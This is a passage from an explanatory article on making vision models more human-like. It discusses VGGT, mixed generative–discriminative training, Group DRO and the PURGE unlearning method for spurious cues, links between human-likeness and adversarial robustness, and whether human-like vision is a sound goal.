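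VGGT also had difficulty with the same sets as people. People were right 63% of the time on the sets where VGGT's confidence was lowest and 92.5% of the time where it was highest. Sets that VGGT solved only in its later layers took people about a second longer than those it solved early, and this relationship remained statistically significant after controlling for the model's confidence.

DINOv2 is the first stage of VGGT, so it must already encode much of the information needed for the task, and VGGT's later layers make that information usable. But multi-view training alone is not enough, since none of the other three multi-view models tested reached the human level. This training also requires data on depth and camera position. The study doesn't test whether VGGT names objects more as people do.

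*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varied the training objective while keeping the architecture and data the same. Discriminative training teaches a network to choose the right label. Generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur at all. The researchers used a type of network that can do both and trained 11 versions with different values of α:

objective = α × generative objective + (1 − α) × discriminative objective

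A mixture was the most human-like version on each of six comparisons with people. The best α was about 0.3 for using the same image regions as people, 0.5 to 0.6 for most of the other tests, and 0.8 for matching how people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures. Shape bias rose steadily with α and came close to 70% in the best mixtures. A plausible reason is that local texture is often enough to choose a label, but an image has to make sense as a whole to be likely.

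The purely generative version never learned to name categories, so its failure is less informative than it seems, and the researchers left it out of part of the shape-bias analysis as unreliable. The results also don't identify a single best mixture, because the α that gives the most human-like regions differs from the one that gives the most human-like uncertainty. This kind of training is also unstable and takes a lot of compute. Some of the benefit may be available with less, since earlier research cited in the paper found that blurring the input of an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the human-likeness of generative models.

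### Weakening a known misleading cue

When developers already know which cue is misleading, the simplest way to counter it is to give the rare combinations more weight. In the earlier cow and camel example, the background rule was right more often than the animal rule. If each of the four groups counts equally, the background rule scores 50% and the animal rule 90%, so training favours the animal rule. Group DRO, from the researchers who made the Waterbirds dataset, goes further and concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

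*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares this with a new method, PURGE, on Waterbirds. All the networks in the table started from the same version of CLIP.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
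| PURGE | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points but lowered average accuracy by 10 points. Such a loss is expected, because the background usually indicates the correct label. The method also requires someone to have labelled the groups, as does measuring worst-group accuracy.

The most successful version of PURGE reduces the labelling. A language model suggests things that often appear with an object, and a detector finds them in photographs. The "retain" set contains photographs of the object with little of the suspected cue, and the "forget" set contains photographs of the cue without the object. The researchers ask the model whether the object is present and fine-tune it with:

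loss = retain loss + λ × forget loss

The retain loss rewards "yes" when the object is there. The forget loss penalises "yes" when only the cue is there, and the penalty fades as the model's probability of answering "yes" falls below its original level. For vision–language models, the researchers kept the image encoder fixed, so the training changes how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output.

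PURGE raised worst-group accuracy on the researchers' own test of objects and surroundings from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. On 4,000 questions about whether an object was present, it corrected 940 of LLaVA's mistakes and introduced 12. Across three such comparisons, fewer than 1% of answers changed from right to wrong, and most of these involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects. An ideal observer would rely on the scene in such cases, so some of the new mistakes may come from discarding useful context.

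These losses look much smaller than those in the SpuriVerse experiment, where fine-tuning on misleading pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. But the vision–language tests cover only false reports and spurious cues, and similar training could harm other abilities, such as reading text in an image. The paper also gives two scores, 71.9% and 78.3%, for what appears to be the same version of LLaVA on the same benchmark, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

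### Are more human-like models harder to fool?

People are much less sensitive than networks to adversarial perturbations, so a more human-like network might resist them better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 models using the Brain-Score collection of 106 benchmarks. They attacked each model with a standard set of four methods, changing pixel values by at most a quarter, a half or one level out of 255.

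Average scores predicted resistance poorly. Similarity to neural activity explained at most 13% of the variation between models. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant effect under the stronger ones. Performance on practical tests, such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27%.

Individual benchmarks varied widely in how well they predicted resistance to attacks. Many of the best predictors involved texture or shape, including shape bias on cue-conflict images and the match to neural responses to textures. Scores on many benchmarks of human behaviour correlated negatively with resistance to the stronger attacks. A developer who makes a model more human-like by one of these measures could therefore also make it easier to fool.

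The study doesn't show that increasing shape bias would protect a model. Adversarial training raises shape bias on the cue-conflict test, so such training could explain both the shape bias and the robustness. With 106 benchmarks and three attack strengths, some high correlations would also occur by chance. The attacks were also weaker than most of those described earlier, which allowed changes of two levels or more.

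### Is human-like vision the right goal?

The best argument for human-like vision is that people could predict when a model will fail. If a robot and its operator have trouble with the same views of an object, the operator knows when to slow the robot down or add a camera. VGGT comes close to this on one task, since its confidence tracks how difficult people find each example. The small study by Colin and colleagues tentatively suggested that human-like categories also make a model easier to understand, although Zimmermann and colleagues found no such advantage for models with more human-like mistakes.

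Human-like mistakes are easier to anticipate, however, but harder for a human reviewer to catch, because the reviewer will miss the errors they share with the model. Suppose a model and a reviewer each classify 95% of 10,000 images correctly, and the reviewer judges every image without seeing the model's answers. The model makes 500 mistakes. If the two observers' mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer is also wrong on about 25 of those images. That number rises to about 260 with an error consistency of 0.5, and to all 500 with an error consistency of 1.

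Some human habits are also not worth copying. For example, people often overlook pre-ticked boxes, which a shopping agent should notice. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* warns that human-likeness does not guarantee safety or fairness.

A further objection is that unfamiliar cues can carry real information, as colour and texture do in many medical and satellite images. Useful unfamiliar cues are hard to distinguish from shortcuts. Fel and colleagues face this problem with ImageNet, where the most accurate networks may have surpassed people or may be exploiting quirks of the dataset. Testing under a distribution shift can help. A metal token that identifies a hospital stops predicting pneumonia when the X-rays come from elsewhere, while a real sign of the disease should still predict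 it, even if no doctor has noticed that sign.

One compromise is for a model to share human categories but use whatever cues work, as long as it reports them. A system could apply the label "pneumonia" to the same condition a doctor would, but detect it from a faint texture and report that texture to the doctor. For giving instructions, shared categories matter more than shared cues, since people who ask for a "cow" mean the animal and seldom care how the system recognises it. Teaching networks broad human categories is a step towards this compromise.

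Getting a model to report the cues it uses is the harder part of the problem. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected judgements of which picture was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background, and used them to train a similarity measure that takes the aspect as text. Such a measure could help a model report that two scans are alike in one respect and different in another, but it would not establish which respect decided a diagnosis. Checking that would still require counterfactual tests, including tests of cues missing from the model's report. Some cues may also have no name, like the faint patterns that let a network learn about deer from pictures of cats. A system could show examples of such a cue, but people can be confident about what the examples have in common and still disagree, as they did about DINOv2's features.
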